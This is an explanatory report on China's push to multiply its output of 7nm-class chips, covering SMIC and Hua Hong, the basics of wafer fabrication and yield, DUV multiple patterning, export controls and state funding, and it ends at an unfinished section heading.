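# China's plan to multiply its output of 7nm and more advanced chips by 2030

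## Wafers, process nodes and yield

In February 2026 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported in *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* that China's leading chipmakers, with strong state backing, aim to raise their output of advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. One source also described a target of 500,000 additional wafers of capacity by 2030. Nikkei Asia gave no unit of time for any of these figures. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. "Advanced" here means chips of the 7-nanometre (7nm) class and denser, although Nikkei Asia's wording also includes 10nm.

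### The companies

A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. China's largest is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, which leads the country's work on advanced chips. The United States has put SMIC on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reported revenue of $9.33 billion for the year and ranked the company second in the world among "pure-play" foundries, which sell no chips of their own. Rankings that include Samsung, which also sells its own chips, place SMIC third.

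Hua Hong Group is the second-largest Chinese foundry business. Its listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, long concentrated on older kinds of chips. Shanghai Huali Microelectronics (Huali), which is preparing a 7nm process, was a sister company until September 2026, when the listed company, now called Hua Hong Grace, completed its purchase of 97.4988% of Huali, according to Chen (2026) in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*. Hua Hong Group remains the indirect parent, and Shanghai's state-asset regulator remains the ultimate controller, according to 黄 (2026) in *收购华力微！“半导体巨头”华虹宏力股本完成变更，12英寸产能迎来补强*.

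Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, including the Kirin processors in its phones and the Ascend processors for AI. It also has links to several newer chip factories in southern China, and one of Nikkei Asia's sources said Huawei has given Hua Hong technical support.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry and the usual benchmark for other foundries. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts TSMC's volume at about 1.3 million wafers a month across old and new processes. Huawei was one of TSMC's biggest customers until US export controls ended the business in late 2020. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers and is the only maker of the most advanced type.

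### From wafer to chip

Manufacturers slice wafers from a cylinder of very pure silicon and polish them smooth. Wafers are usually 300 mm (12 inches) across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle that follows. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the whole wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The wafer then goes into a lithography machine, or scanner, which shines ultraviolet light through a mask bearing the pattern for one layer. The scanner's optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. ASML explains that the scanner prints one copy of the pattern, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next, until copies cover the wafer.

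In the most common type of resist, light makes the areas it strikes soluble, and a developing bath washes them away. Gases or liquid chemicals then etch away the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. For some layers the factory also fires charged atoms into the silicon to adjust how well it conducts. The factory then strips off the remaining resist and repeats the cycle with a new film and mask.

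A modern chip can have up to 100 such layers, and ASML's *How microchips are made* notes that each must line up with the others to within nanometres. According to Li, the process takes thousands of steps and more than three months. At the end, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies, each with one copy of the circuit. A die becomes the chip that a customer buys once it is placed in a protective package with electrical connections.

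The number of dies that fit on a wafer depends on their size. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor measures about 140 square millimetres and a cheap phone processor from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek about 29. By area alone, one wafer has room for roughly 500 Kirin dies or 2,400 MediaTek dies. The real counts are somewhat lower because rectangular dies cannot fill a round wafer.

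The size of the features a scanner can print depends largely on the wavelength of its light, with shorter wavelengths able to form smaller features. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older family. The best of them use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, which lets them resolve finer detail than they could through air. This is called immersion lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which they focus with mirrors because glass absorbs it. Chipmakers that own both kinds use EUV for the layers with the smallest features and DUV for the rest. Export restrictions bar ASML from selling EUV machines to China, as heise notes, so Chinese foundries print even their finest layers with DUV light, building up a single layer in several passes (multiple patterning).

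### What a node name means

The industry sorts manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, and names them in nanometres. Until the mid-1990s, the number roughly matched two lengths on the chip. One was the length of a transistor's gate, the electrode that turns this electronic switch on and off, and the other was half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both lengths by about 30%, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fitted on the same silicon.

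Later these measurements diverged, while the numbers in the node names kept shrinking. Moore gives examples in *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The 130nm node had 70 nm gates. Intel's 22nm process of 2011 had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next), and 8 nm fins (the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current). At the 5nm node, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart and neighbouring wires 36 nm apart, so neither distance matches the name. Companies also name their nodes differently. For example, the reference site WikiChip equates Intel's 10nm with the foundries' 7nm.

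A "7nm-class" process is comparable to those that TSMC and others sold as 7nm, which hold about 100 million transistors per square millimetre by Moore's figure. SMIC avoids nanometre names for its newer processes. It counts upward from its 14nm process as N+1, N+2 and N+3, as co-founder Xie Zhifeng explained in an interview summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026). N+2 is 7nm-class, and N+3 is its denser successor, which some people call "5nm-like".

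SMIC's N+3 process is less dense than a 5nm label implies. STEEL Team and colleagues examined cross-sections of the Kirin 9030, which is made on N+3, and calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. The same method gave 107.7 million for N6, TSMC's improved version of its 7nm process. They put TSMC's 5nm process at about 138 million, which makes N+3 about 18% less dense. Half a year earlier, another teardown firm, TechInsights, had classed N+3 as a scaled 7nm-class process in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), and described it as "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

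People who say "5nm-like" are often referring to performance. Xie defends this usage, arguing that the name of the process is secondary if a system delivers the speed and efficiency its users need. Performance is a looser basis for comparison than density, though, because speed also depends on the chip's design and packaging, and a good design can make up for some of what the process lacks. Claims about performance also have to match measurements. In STEEL Team and colleagues' comparison, the Kirin 9030 Pro performed about as well as leading Android phones from three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power processor cores did 20% more integer arithmetic on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core did on 4.5 watts, or more than five times as much work for the same energy. That gap reflects both Apple's core designs and the newer TSMC processes it uses, and the comparison doesn't show how much each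 contributes.

### Why AI processors need advanced nodes

An AI processor spends most of its time multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, and it runs faster when it does more of these operations at once. A die with more transistors can hold more arithmetic units and more memory near them. TSMC says its 7nm process fits three times as much logic into a given area as its 16nm process. Logic that fills 600 square millimetres at 7nm would therefore need about 1,800 at 16nm. Standard scanners expose a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, so the designer would have to split the processor across several dies. Moving data between dies takes time and energy.

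The other gain is lower energy use per operation, since a chip that runs at the same speed on less power uses proportionally less energy for each operation. TSMC advertises a power saving of up to 55% for 7nm over 16nm, and on another page about 65% at equal speed over an enhanced 16nm process. With the first figure, a fixed supply of electricity supports about 2.2 times as many operations, and with the second, nearly 2.9 times. These are TSMC's claims about its own products, but it is not in dispute that 7nm uses less power. The saving matters a great deal in data centres, where power and cooling limit how many processors an operator can run. Chips made on an older node can perform the same calculations, but they need more silicon and more electricity.

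Chinese chip designers have few manufacturers to choose from at advanced nodes. A chip executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese developers used to turn to TSMC or Samsung by default but have now moved to domestic manufacturers, where capacity is so scarce that central and local governments help allocate it.

### Capacity, output and yield

Capacity is the number of wafers that a factory's installed lines could process, normally per month. It is an estimate that depends on the product. A layer that needs three exposures occupies a scanner for about three times as long as a layer that needs one, so the same machines can process fewer wafers of a more demanding design. Wafers started are those the factory actually feeds into the line, which may be fewer than capacity allows because orders are low or some machines still need adjustment. Finished wafers are those that come out months later, excluding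 any that broke or failed inspection along the way. Output is the number of wafers the lines actually process. Yield is the share of dies on a finished wafer that work.

In this example with invented numbers, two factories each have a capacity of 10,000 wafers a month and make the same chip, with 100 dies per wafer.

| Per month | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (wafers) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
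| Wafers started | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Wafers finished | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Dies on finished wafers | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Yield | 80% | 40% |
| Working chips | 720,000 | 240,000 |

The two have equal capacity, but A ships three times as many chips because it finishes 1.5 times as many wafers and has twice the yield. The difference between capacity and output matters for the Chinese targets because Nikkei Asia described the 100,000 wafers as output and the additional 500,000 as capacity.

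In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC had a monthly capacity of 1.1168 million wafers and a utilisation rate of 97.3%, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC defines utilisation as wafers produced divided by estimated capacity for the quarter. It sold 3.03 million wafers, about 91% of the 3.35 million it could have made in three full months at the stated capacity. Sales were lower probably because some lines started up during the quarter and some finished wafers had not yet gone to customers.

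SMIC reports its wafer counts in 8-inch equivalents, so they need converting before they can be compared with the targets. It counts each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 wafers, the ratio of the two areas. Its 1.1168 million wafers a month are therefore equivalent to about 496,000 12-inch wafers. That total covers all its processes, most of which are far less advanced than 7nm. Outsiders have to estimate how many of the wafers are advanced. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as "advanced".

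Yield is even harder to observe from outside, and defects reduce it most for large chips. A single speck of dust can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to be hit by one. If defects are scattered at random, the simplest model gives a yield of e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, a phone processor of 1 square centimetre yields about 82% and an AI processor of 6 square centimetres about 30%, even on the same production line. Designers can recover some of the loss by building in spare units and switching off the damaged ones.

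Multiple patterning tends to lower yield, heise notes, because each additional pass through the machines can introduce a defect or a misalignment. When TSMC replaced some of the DUV steps in its 7nm process with EUV to create N6, the number of masks fell, and TSMC reports that yield rose even for customers who kept their old designs and die sizes.

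## 2019 to 2023: how SMIC made 7nm chips without EUV machines

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which Nikkei and others later identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how US officials tried to stop the delivery but found they had no legal means to do so. US rules covered most foreign-made technology bound for China only if American components made up more than 25% of its value. The Commerce Department audited the machine, and one of Reuters' sources said its American content was below that threshold.

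The officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to do so in June 2019, and Rutte received a US intelligence report on the risks when he visited the White House on 18 July. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. Reuters reported that the Dutch government made this decision under US pressure, although Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) attributes the ban to US rules of 2019. ASML said in June 2026 that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

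On 18 December 2020 the US Department of Commerce added SMIC itself to the Entity List, citing the company's ties to China's military industry. US exporters now needed a licence to sell to SMIC. The department would normally refuse one for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below, and would judge other items case by case. Most machines that work at 7nm also work at 14nm or 28nm, so they were arguably not "uniquely required" for advanced chips. The law firm Hughes Hubbard noted in *Commerce adds seventy-seven parties to export blacklist* that the rule did not specify which items met the test.

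US officials saw the listing as a precaution. One told reporters that SMIC mostly made older chips and did not yet have the technology for 10nm and below. To get there, the official said, "they certainly would need a U.S. tool", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020).

The trade press also doubted that SMIC was near 7nm. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, called reports of a SMIC 7nm process incorrect and traced them to the company's own comparisons of its N+1 process with rivals' 7nm. In one such comparison, on a conference call quoted by CDRinfo, co-chief executive Liang Mong Song said that N+1 used 57% less power than SMIC's 14nm process and shrank logic circuits by 63%, which made it very similar to 7nm on both counts. But its performance gain was only 20%, against about 35% for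 the competition. When the Chinese design company Innosilicon completed a chip design for N+1 in 2020, eeNews Europe's *China's Innosilicon tapes out on SMIC's nearly 7nm process* described the process as closer to 10nm.

### The bitcoin miner and the Kirin 9000S

In July 2022 TechInsights reported in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC appeared to have made the chip in a cryptocurrency-mining machine with 7nm technology. SemiAnalysis reported in *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* that the chip measured only 19.3 square millimetres and that its designer, MinerVa, had stated that production began in July 2021. SMIC had then been on the Entity List for seven months. SemiAnalysis called the process N+2, but TechInsights identified it as N+1 in its follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, and that name is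 still used.

It was debatable whether N+1 counted as a 7nm process, because its gates and wires were as far apart as those in TSMC's 10nm process and its fins were further apart (Jones, 2022, *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*). But SMIC saved space by using shorter standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip, and a narrower barrier between neighbouring cells. The standard cells were six wiring tracks high, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's 10nm process. Jones put the resulting density at 89 million transistors per square millimetre and concluded that N+1 was a 7nm-class process. TSMC's first 7nm process has 91.2 million, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*.

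According to Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, TechInsights also noted that SMIC had gone from 14nm to 7nm in two years, while TSMC took three years from 16nm and Samsung took five from 14nm. But TSMC and Samsung had no working example to follow. SemiAnalysis wrote that the first images suggested a close copy of TSMC's process. Jones acknowledged that SMIC might have adopted parts of that process but found many differences.

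The miner chip was weak evidence of what SMIC could manufacture in quantity. Mining chips tolerate variation between transistors better than most chips do. TechInsights wrote that the process might lead to a "true" 7nm process with dense memory cells as well as logic. The chip's small size also raised its yield. With one fatal defect per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives 82% working dies at 19.3 square millimetres but 34% at 107 square millimetres, the size of the phone processor that followed. Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited".

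That phone processor was HiSilicon's Kirin 9000S, which TechInsights found in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro in September 2023. TechInsights recognised SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die. Its first measurements showed a process finer than SMIC's 14nm but coarser than the 5nm processes it had examined. After measuring the spacing of the gates, fins and lowest metal wires, it concluded that the process was 7nm. The process was N+2, SMIC's second 7nm generation. According to TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, N+2 was the first 7nm process from a Chinese foundry to support everything a complete phone processor needs, including built-in memory. Jones had suggested a year earlier that SMIC could reach a second-generation 7nm process in 2023 by tightening the spacings of N+1.

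A teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but Abt cautions that it cannot identify the machines that made them. The conclusion that SMIC worked without EUV therefore rests on the sales record, since ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines and shipped none to China. It is also plausible because multiple patterning can produce 7nm features with DUV light.

### The limit of a single exposure

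The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML uses to describe its machines:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, including the resist and how light passes through the mask. Engineers can lower k1 with various techniques, but not below its physical limit of 0.25.

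ASML's best DUV machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With 193 nm light, the smallest half-pitch they could print in one exposure is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, or a pitch of about 71 nm. Real scanners come close to this limit. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) describes an ASML immersion scanner with a resolution of 38 nm. *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes* (Raley, Mack and colleagues, 2018) takes 80 nm as the smallest pitch that immersion lithography can reach in one exposure.

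A 7nm process needs much finer patterns. In TSMC's first version, the gates were 57 nm apart and the closest wires 40 nm apart, according to WikiChip Fuse. An EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 has a theoretical half-pitch limit of 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 10.2 nm, or a pitch of about 20 nm. In *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications*, the Belgian research centre imec puts the practical limit for a single EUV exposure at a pitch of 30 to 32 nm. A single exposure can therefore still print wires 40 nm apart.

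### Building one layer in several passes

The most direct way past the limit is to split a layer's lines between two masks. The factory prints every second line with the first mask and etches those lines into a hard film under the resist. It then applies fresh resist, prints the remaining lines in the gaps with the second mask, and etches again. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. Perfectly interleaving two patterns with an 80 nm pitch would give a 40 nm pitch, but Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* (2016) puts the reduction at 30%, from 80 nm to 56 nm. Some layers need a third mask (LELELE).

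Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) halves the pitch with only one exposure for the lines. Raley and colleagues followed wafers through the process with an electron microscope:

1. The scanner prints lines in the resist at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. An etching machine transfers them into the layer below, which leaves a row of temporary ridges called mandrels.
3. A deposition machine coats the ridges with a thin, even film that also covers their side walls.
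4. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces and then removes the ridges. The film from the side walls remains standing as pairs of narrow lines called spacers.
5. The factory uses the spacers as a mask and etches their pattern into the hard film underneath, now at a pitch of 40 nm.

Suppose the ridges are 20 nm wide and the film is 20 nm thick. Each 80 nm stretch then contains a spacer, a gap where the ridge stood, a second spacer and a gap before the next pair, all 20 nm wide. The film's thickness determines the lines' width, and a deposition machine can control that thickness far more finely than a scanner can print.

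Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the process. The first spacers are the template for a new set of ridges, which get their own spacers, so each printed line becomes four. Raley and colleagues reduced the pitch from 120 nm to 30 nm this way. The same method can reduce an 80 nm pitch to 20 nm, which Jones considers small enough even for a 3nm process.

Spacers can only produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs separate pieces of wire. The factory therefore needs more exposures to cut the lines, or to block parts of them before it adds the metal. Chip designers also have to use more regular layouts, with the wires in each layer running mostly in one direction.

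Foundries choose a method for each layer. Raley and colleagues reproduce a forecast from the consultancy IC Knowledge for 7nm processes with and without EUV:

| Layer | Pitch | DUV only (2018) | With EUV (late 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 29–30 nm | SAQP | SAQP |
| Gates | 56–57 nm | SADP | SADP |
| Contacts to the transistors | 56–57 nm | LELELE | EUV |
| Finest metal wires | 40 nm (36 nm with EUV) | SADP | EUV |
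| Vias (vertical links between wires) | about 60 nm | LELELE | EUV |

The spacings in SMIC's N+1 process were somewhat looser, so SMIC's choices may differ for some layers. In the forecast, the fins and gates are made with DUV even when EUV is available.

### The cost in money and yield

In 2016 ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7nm process that used immersion and multiple patterning, and nine for one that used EUV alone, according to Semiconductor Engineering. ASML was promoting EUV at the time, and no foundry has made 7nm chips with EUV alone, so the real difference is smaller. For one fine metal layer, Raley and colleagues count three immersion exposures (one for SAQP and two for cuts), compared with one EUV exposure.

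Even with those extra exposures, DUV was a reasonable choice when the first 7nm processes were in development. An EUV scanner in 2016 handled about 75 wafers an hour and was down 20% to 30% of the time. ASML's NXT:1980i immersion scanners can expose more than 6,000 wafers a day, or about 250 an hour, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*. Three passes through the immersion scanner therefore took about as long as one pass through the EUV scanner. An Intel lithography manager told Semiconductor Engineering that one EUV exposure had to replace at least three DUV masks, along with other process steps, to pay for itself.

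TSMC made its first 7nm process with DUV alone. *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips* (Shilov, 2018) reported that volume production began in April 2018 on machines TSMC already had, using triple and quadruple patterning. TSMC first used EUV in an improved version, N7+, which entered mass production in the second quarter of 2019. SMIC was therefore following a route its main competitor had already shown to work on a large scale.

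Besides scanner time, every additional pass involves coating, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring the wafer, and SADP and SAQP add deposition steps. The factory needs more machines for each of these steps to produce the same number of wafers, and each wafer spends longer in production. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists hundreds of steps for the Kirin 9000S.

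Losses also compound from pass to pass, so a foundry that uses many passes needs each one to be almost perfect. To illustrate with invented loss rates, if each extra lithography pass spoiled 0.5% of the dies, 25 extra passes (the difference between ASML's two counts) would leave 88% of them intact. If each pass spoiled 1%, 78% would be left intact.

LELE also depends on overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* gives an overlay of 1.3 nm for ASML's NXT:2100i when different machines print the two patterns. In LELE, both sets of lines have to line up with an earlier layer. If each is off by 1.3 nm independently, the typical error between the two is 1.3 × √2, or about 1.8 nm. At a pitch of 56 nm, gaps that should all be 28 nm wide would alternate between 29.8 and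 26.2 nm. A third mask adds another error, and older scanners are less accurate.

SADP and SAQP avoid this error because the spacers form against the ridges and need no second alignment, but they can introduce other errors. An SAQP pattern contains three kinds of width, which depend on separate steps and must all match, and the later cuts must still land on the right lines. Raley and colleagues found that at a pitch of 30 nm, the variation in the gaps reached about 12% of their width. The lines varied by only about 6%, because the two edges of a spacer follow each other closely. Rough edges were a weakness of EUV at the time, so DUV was not worse in every respect.

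Despite these difficulties, a DUV-only process can achieve good yields. TSMC reported that the defect density of its first 7nm process fell faster than in any earlier node and levelled off at a similar value to theirs. But TSMC could buy whatever tools it wanted, and it had used its short-lived 10nm process largely to learn how to raise yields. SMIC went straight from 14nm to N+1 under export restrictions. Clarke therefore expected SMIC's 7nm production to be more complex and considerably more expensive, with lower yields.

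Jones thought SMIC could in theory reach 5nm or even 3nm using DUV, but only with many more cut masks, tighter restrictions on designers and rapidly rising costs. SMIC has since advanced one step, to its N+3 process.

### The export controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, three months after the report on the bitcoin miner, the US Commerce Department introduced much broader controls on chipmaking equipment for China, which depend on what a factory makes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, a factory counts as advanced if it makes logic chips below 16/14nm, DRAM (working memory) below 18nm, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. US toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA also may not service machines in these factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

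The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other main suppliers, followed in 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. The Dutch government announced its restrictions in June, as Tech Wire Asia's *China defies US pressure as Netherlands' ASML curbs chip machine exports* (2024) reports, but ASML still had licences to ship its top immersion scanners to China until January 2024. The government partly revoked one of these licences shortly before it expired, affecting a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

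The Dutch export rules covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, but did not cover the older NXT:1970i and 1980i until September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Yet the older machines were also useful for advanced chips. ASML's product brief, which Wccftech quotes, recommended the NXT:1980Di for multiple patterning and "advanced nodes".

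The United States extended its own rules to some of these older scanners on 17 October 2023, but only for a limited number of advanced factories. A Chinese company could still buy an NXT:1980Di for a factory that made 28nm chips, because the Dutch rules did not cover the model and the US rules did not cover the factory. Even if the machine stayed there, it could take over work from a newer scanner and free that scanner for 7nm production.

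Controls on particular factories are also hard to keep up to date. Tom's Hardware notes that the Commerce Department has to assess each subsidiary or affiliate of a listed company case by case, so a new one may escape restriction until officials have assessed it. SemiAnalysis also pointed out in 2022 that SMIC could use almost all of its 14nm equipment to make 7nm chips, and accused the department of granting export licences far too freely.

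The rules let SMIC keep the machines it already had. Its 7nm lines widely use NXT:2000i-class scanners. Such machines need constant calibration and new parts, and ChinaTalk reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories for this work. Dutch and Japanese rules still allow this servicing, even for machines that the companies can no longer sell to China. US policy is stricter, and the MATCH Act, a 2026 US bill, is meant to remove the difference.

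ASML did not need a Dutch licence to export the NXT:1980Di until September 2024, and it could go on servicing the scanners it had already delivered. In January 2024 Tom's Hardware expected the Dutch restrictions to prevent SMIC from obtaining more tools to raise its 7nm output, which was reasonable for the NXT:2000i and its successors but not for the NXT:1980Di.

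## 2024 and 2025: state money, tool purchases and a denser process

By the end of 2023, SMIC was making 7nm phone processors for Huawei. Making many more would take money, machines and customers. China had been investing heavily in its chip industry for a decade.

### State funding and the $150 billion

In 2014 foreign factories made 90% of the chips that Chinese companies used. That year the State Council, China's top governing body, approved a plan to spend billions on the chip industry and vowed that China would make every part of its chip supply chain at home by 2030. The government has since spent more than $150 billion, according to the New York Times report *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough* (Tobin, 2026). World Trade Scanner also published the report, under the title *US Restrictions on China Inhibit Advanced Chip Production*.

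Tobin did not break the sum down. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, puts public funding for chipmakers and their equipment and materials suppliers since 2014–15 at an estimated $150 billion. That figure covers the whole industry, including factories for older chips, and CSIS does not estimate how much went into 7nm production.

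Tobin contrasted the spending with China's small output of AI chips. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expected Chinese companies to make only 2% as many AI chips as foreign firms in 2026. Chinese AI chips are generally slower, so the gap in computing power would be wider. He also expected foreign firms to produce 70 times as much memory capacity as Chinese ones. Huawei had said it needed almost two more years to match the AI chips that the US company Nvidia was already selling.

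Advanced chips were only one aim of the spending. CSIS reports that China's capacity for mature chips grew four times faster than global demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the world total. The programme aimed for domestic factories to supply 70% of all chips used in China by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%.

The best-known national fund supplying this money is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". Its third phase began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan in capital, which Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) converts to $49 billion. That is about as much as chipmakers in China spent on equipment in 2024, but much of it may go to toolmakers and software companies. In March 2026, SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of three other chip companies called China's tool industry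 "small, fragmented, and weak" and urged the country to consolidate it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the fund's capital is now moving towards lithography and chip-design software.

Estimates of total support depend on the years they cover. The comparison in Tom's Hardware's *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies*, for example, stops in 2023, so it leaves out the third Big Fund and most payments under the US CHIPS Act of 2022.

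Local governments also own parts of the industry, as Shanghai does with Hua Hong Group. In January 2026 Zhejiang province, south of Shanghai, set five-year targets for designing and making chips at 7nm to 3nm, along with equipment and materials, according to CSIS. No Chinese factory has gone beyond SMIC's N+3, so the lower end of that range is an aspiration.

### Record equipment purchases

Spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose 35% in 2024 to a record $49.6 billion, or 42% of world sales, according to SEMI (2025), the industry's trade association. The total includes machines for packaging and testing chips, as well as spending by foreign-owned factories in China.

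Chipmakers made some of these purchases early to get ahead of export controls. Pan and Goh, writing for Reuters in early 2025, attributed many of them to stockpiling. TrendForce reported that SEMI had also expected demand to cool after US-China tensions led companies to buy early. Chipmakers had reason to hurry because the Dutch licence requirement for ASML's NXT:1980Di took effect in September 2024. China accounted for 47% of ASML's revenue in the third quarter of that year, according to DIGITIMES.

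China's spending on chipmaking tools barely fell in 2025, which suggests that stockpiling was not the main cause. Companies that were mainly stockpiling should have cut spending sharply once they had the machines they wanted. SEMI (2026) put the 2025 total at $49.3 billion, 0.5% less than the year before. It had earlier predicted a 24% fall to $38 billion, as Mobile World Live's *China to maintain chip spend lead despite drop* reported. A TechInsights analyst had expected a 6% fall on a narrower measure and blamed overcapacity as well as export controls. China's share of world sales shrank to about 36%, mainly because spending in Taiwan rose by 90%.

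Total purchases held steady but shifted from foreign to Chinese machines. CSIS puts the domestic share of China's equipment market at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Applied to SEMI's totals, these shares imply that purchases from foreign suppliers fell from about $37 billion to $32 billion, or 14%. Foreign toolmakers therefore probably did sell less to China after the stockpiling, while Chinese toolmakers sold more. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

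Stockpiling explains part of the 2024 record, but continued factory building must explain much of it too. The two are hard to separate because the threat of further controls gave companies a reason to keep buying early in 2025.

Chipmakers spent $99 billion on equipment over these two years. The $150 billion in state funding, spread over 11 years, comes to about $14 billion a year, so they probably paid for most of the equipment from revenue, loans and outside investment. Much of the equipment was for other kinds of chips. SEMI attributes the 2025 spending to mature nodes and "select advanced capacity".

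### The controls of December 2024 and the 50% rule

The US Commerce Department tightened its export controls again on 2 December 2024. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), the department added 140 entities to the Entity List and placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The additions included SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker with reported links to Huawei. The department also restricted certain foreign-made items for 16 entries on the list, nine of them new.

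These controls made Chinese tools more attractive to Chinese factories, and by late 2025 the government was requiring factories to buy them. Reuters reported on 30 December 2025 that chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must show through procurement tenders that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese-made. Authorities usually reject applications that fall short. The government has not published the rule, and Reuters relied on three people familiar with it. One said officials would prefer a much higher share and eventually want plants to use only Chinese equipment.

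Authorities relax the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese suppliers cannot yet provide everything these lines need, so the rule is unlikely to block a 7nm factory. It could help one indirectly, since guaranteed orders from factories that make older types of chips give toolmakers revenue and experience they can use to develop more precise machines.

Reuters' example is Naura, China's largest chip equipment company. A former employee said SMIC preferred American equipment and gave Chinese suppliers little chance until the US restrictions of 2023 left it no choice. Naura has since deployed its etching machines at 14nm, and two sources said it was testing them on a 7nm line at SMIC. Etching capacity is especially important at 7nm because of multiple patterning. Naura has also developed replacements for the parts that hold wafers in place in machines made by the US company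 Lam Research, which can no longer service them.

But a test on a production line is an early stage. A new machine has to match its predecessor's results across thousands of wafers, and small differences can lower the yield. A factory that switches to domestic tools too quickly could therefore produce fewer working chips even as its nominal capacity grows.

### The expansion plans of August 2025

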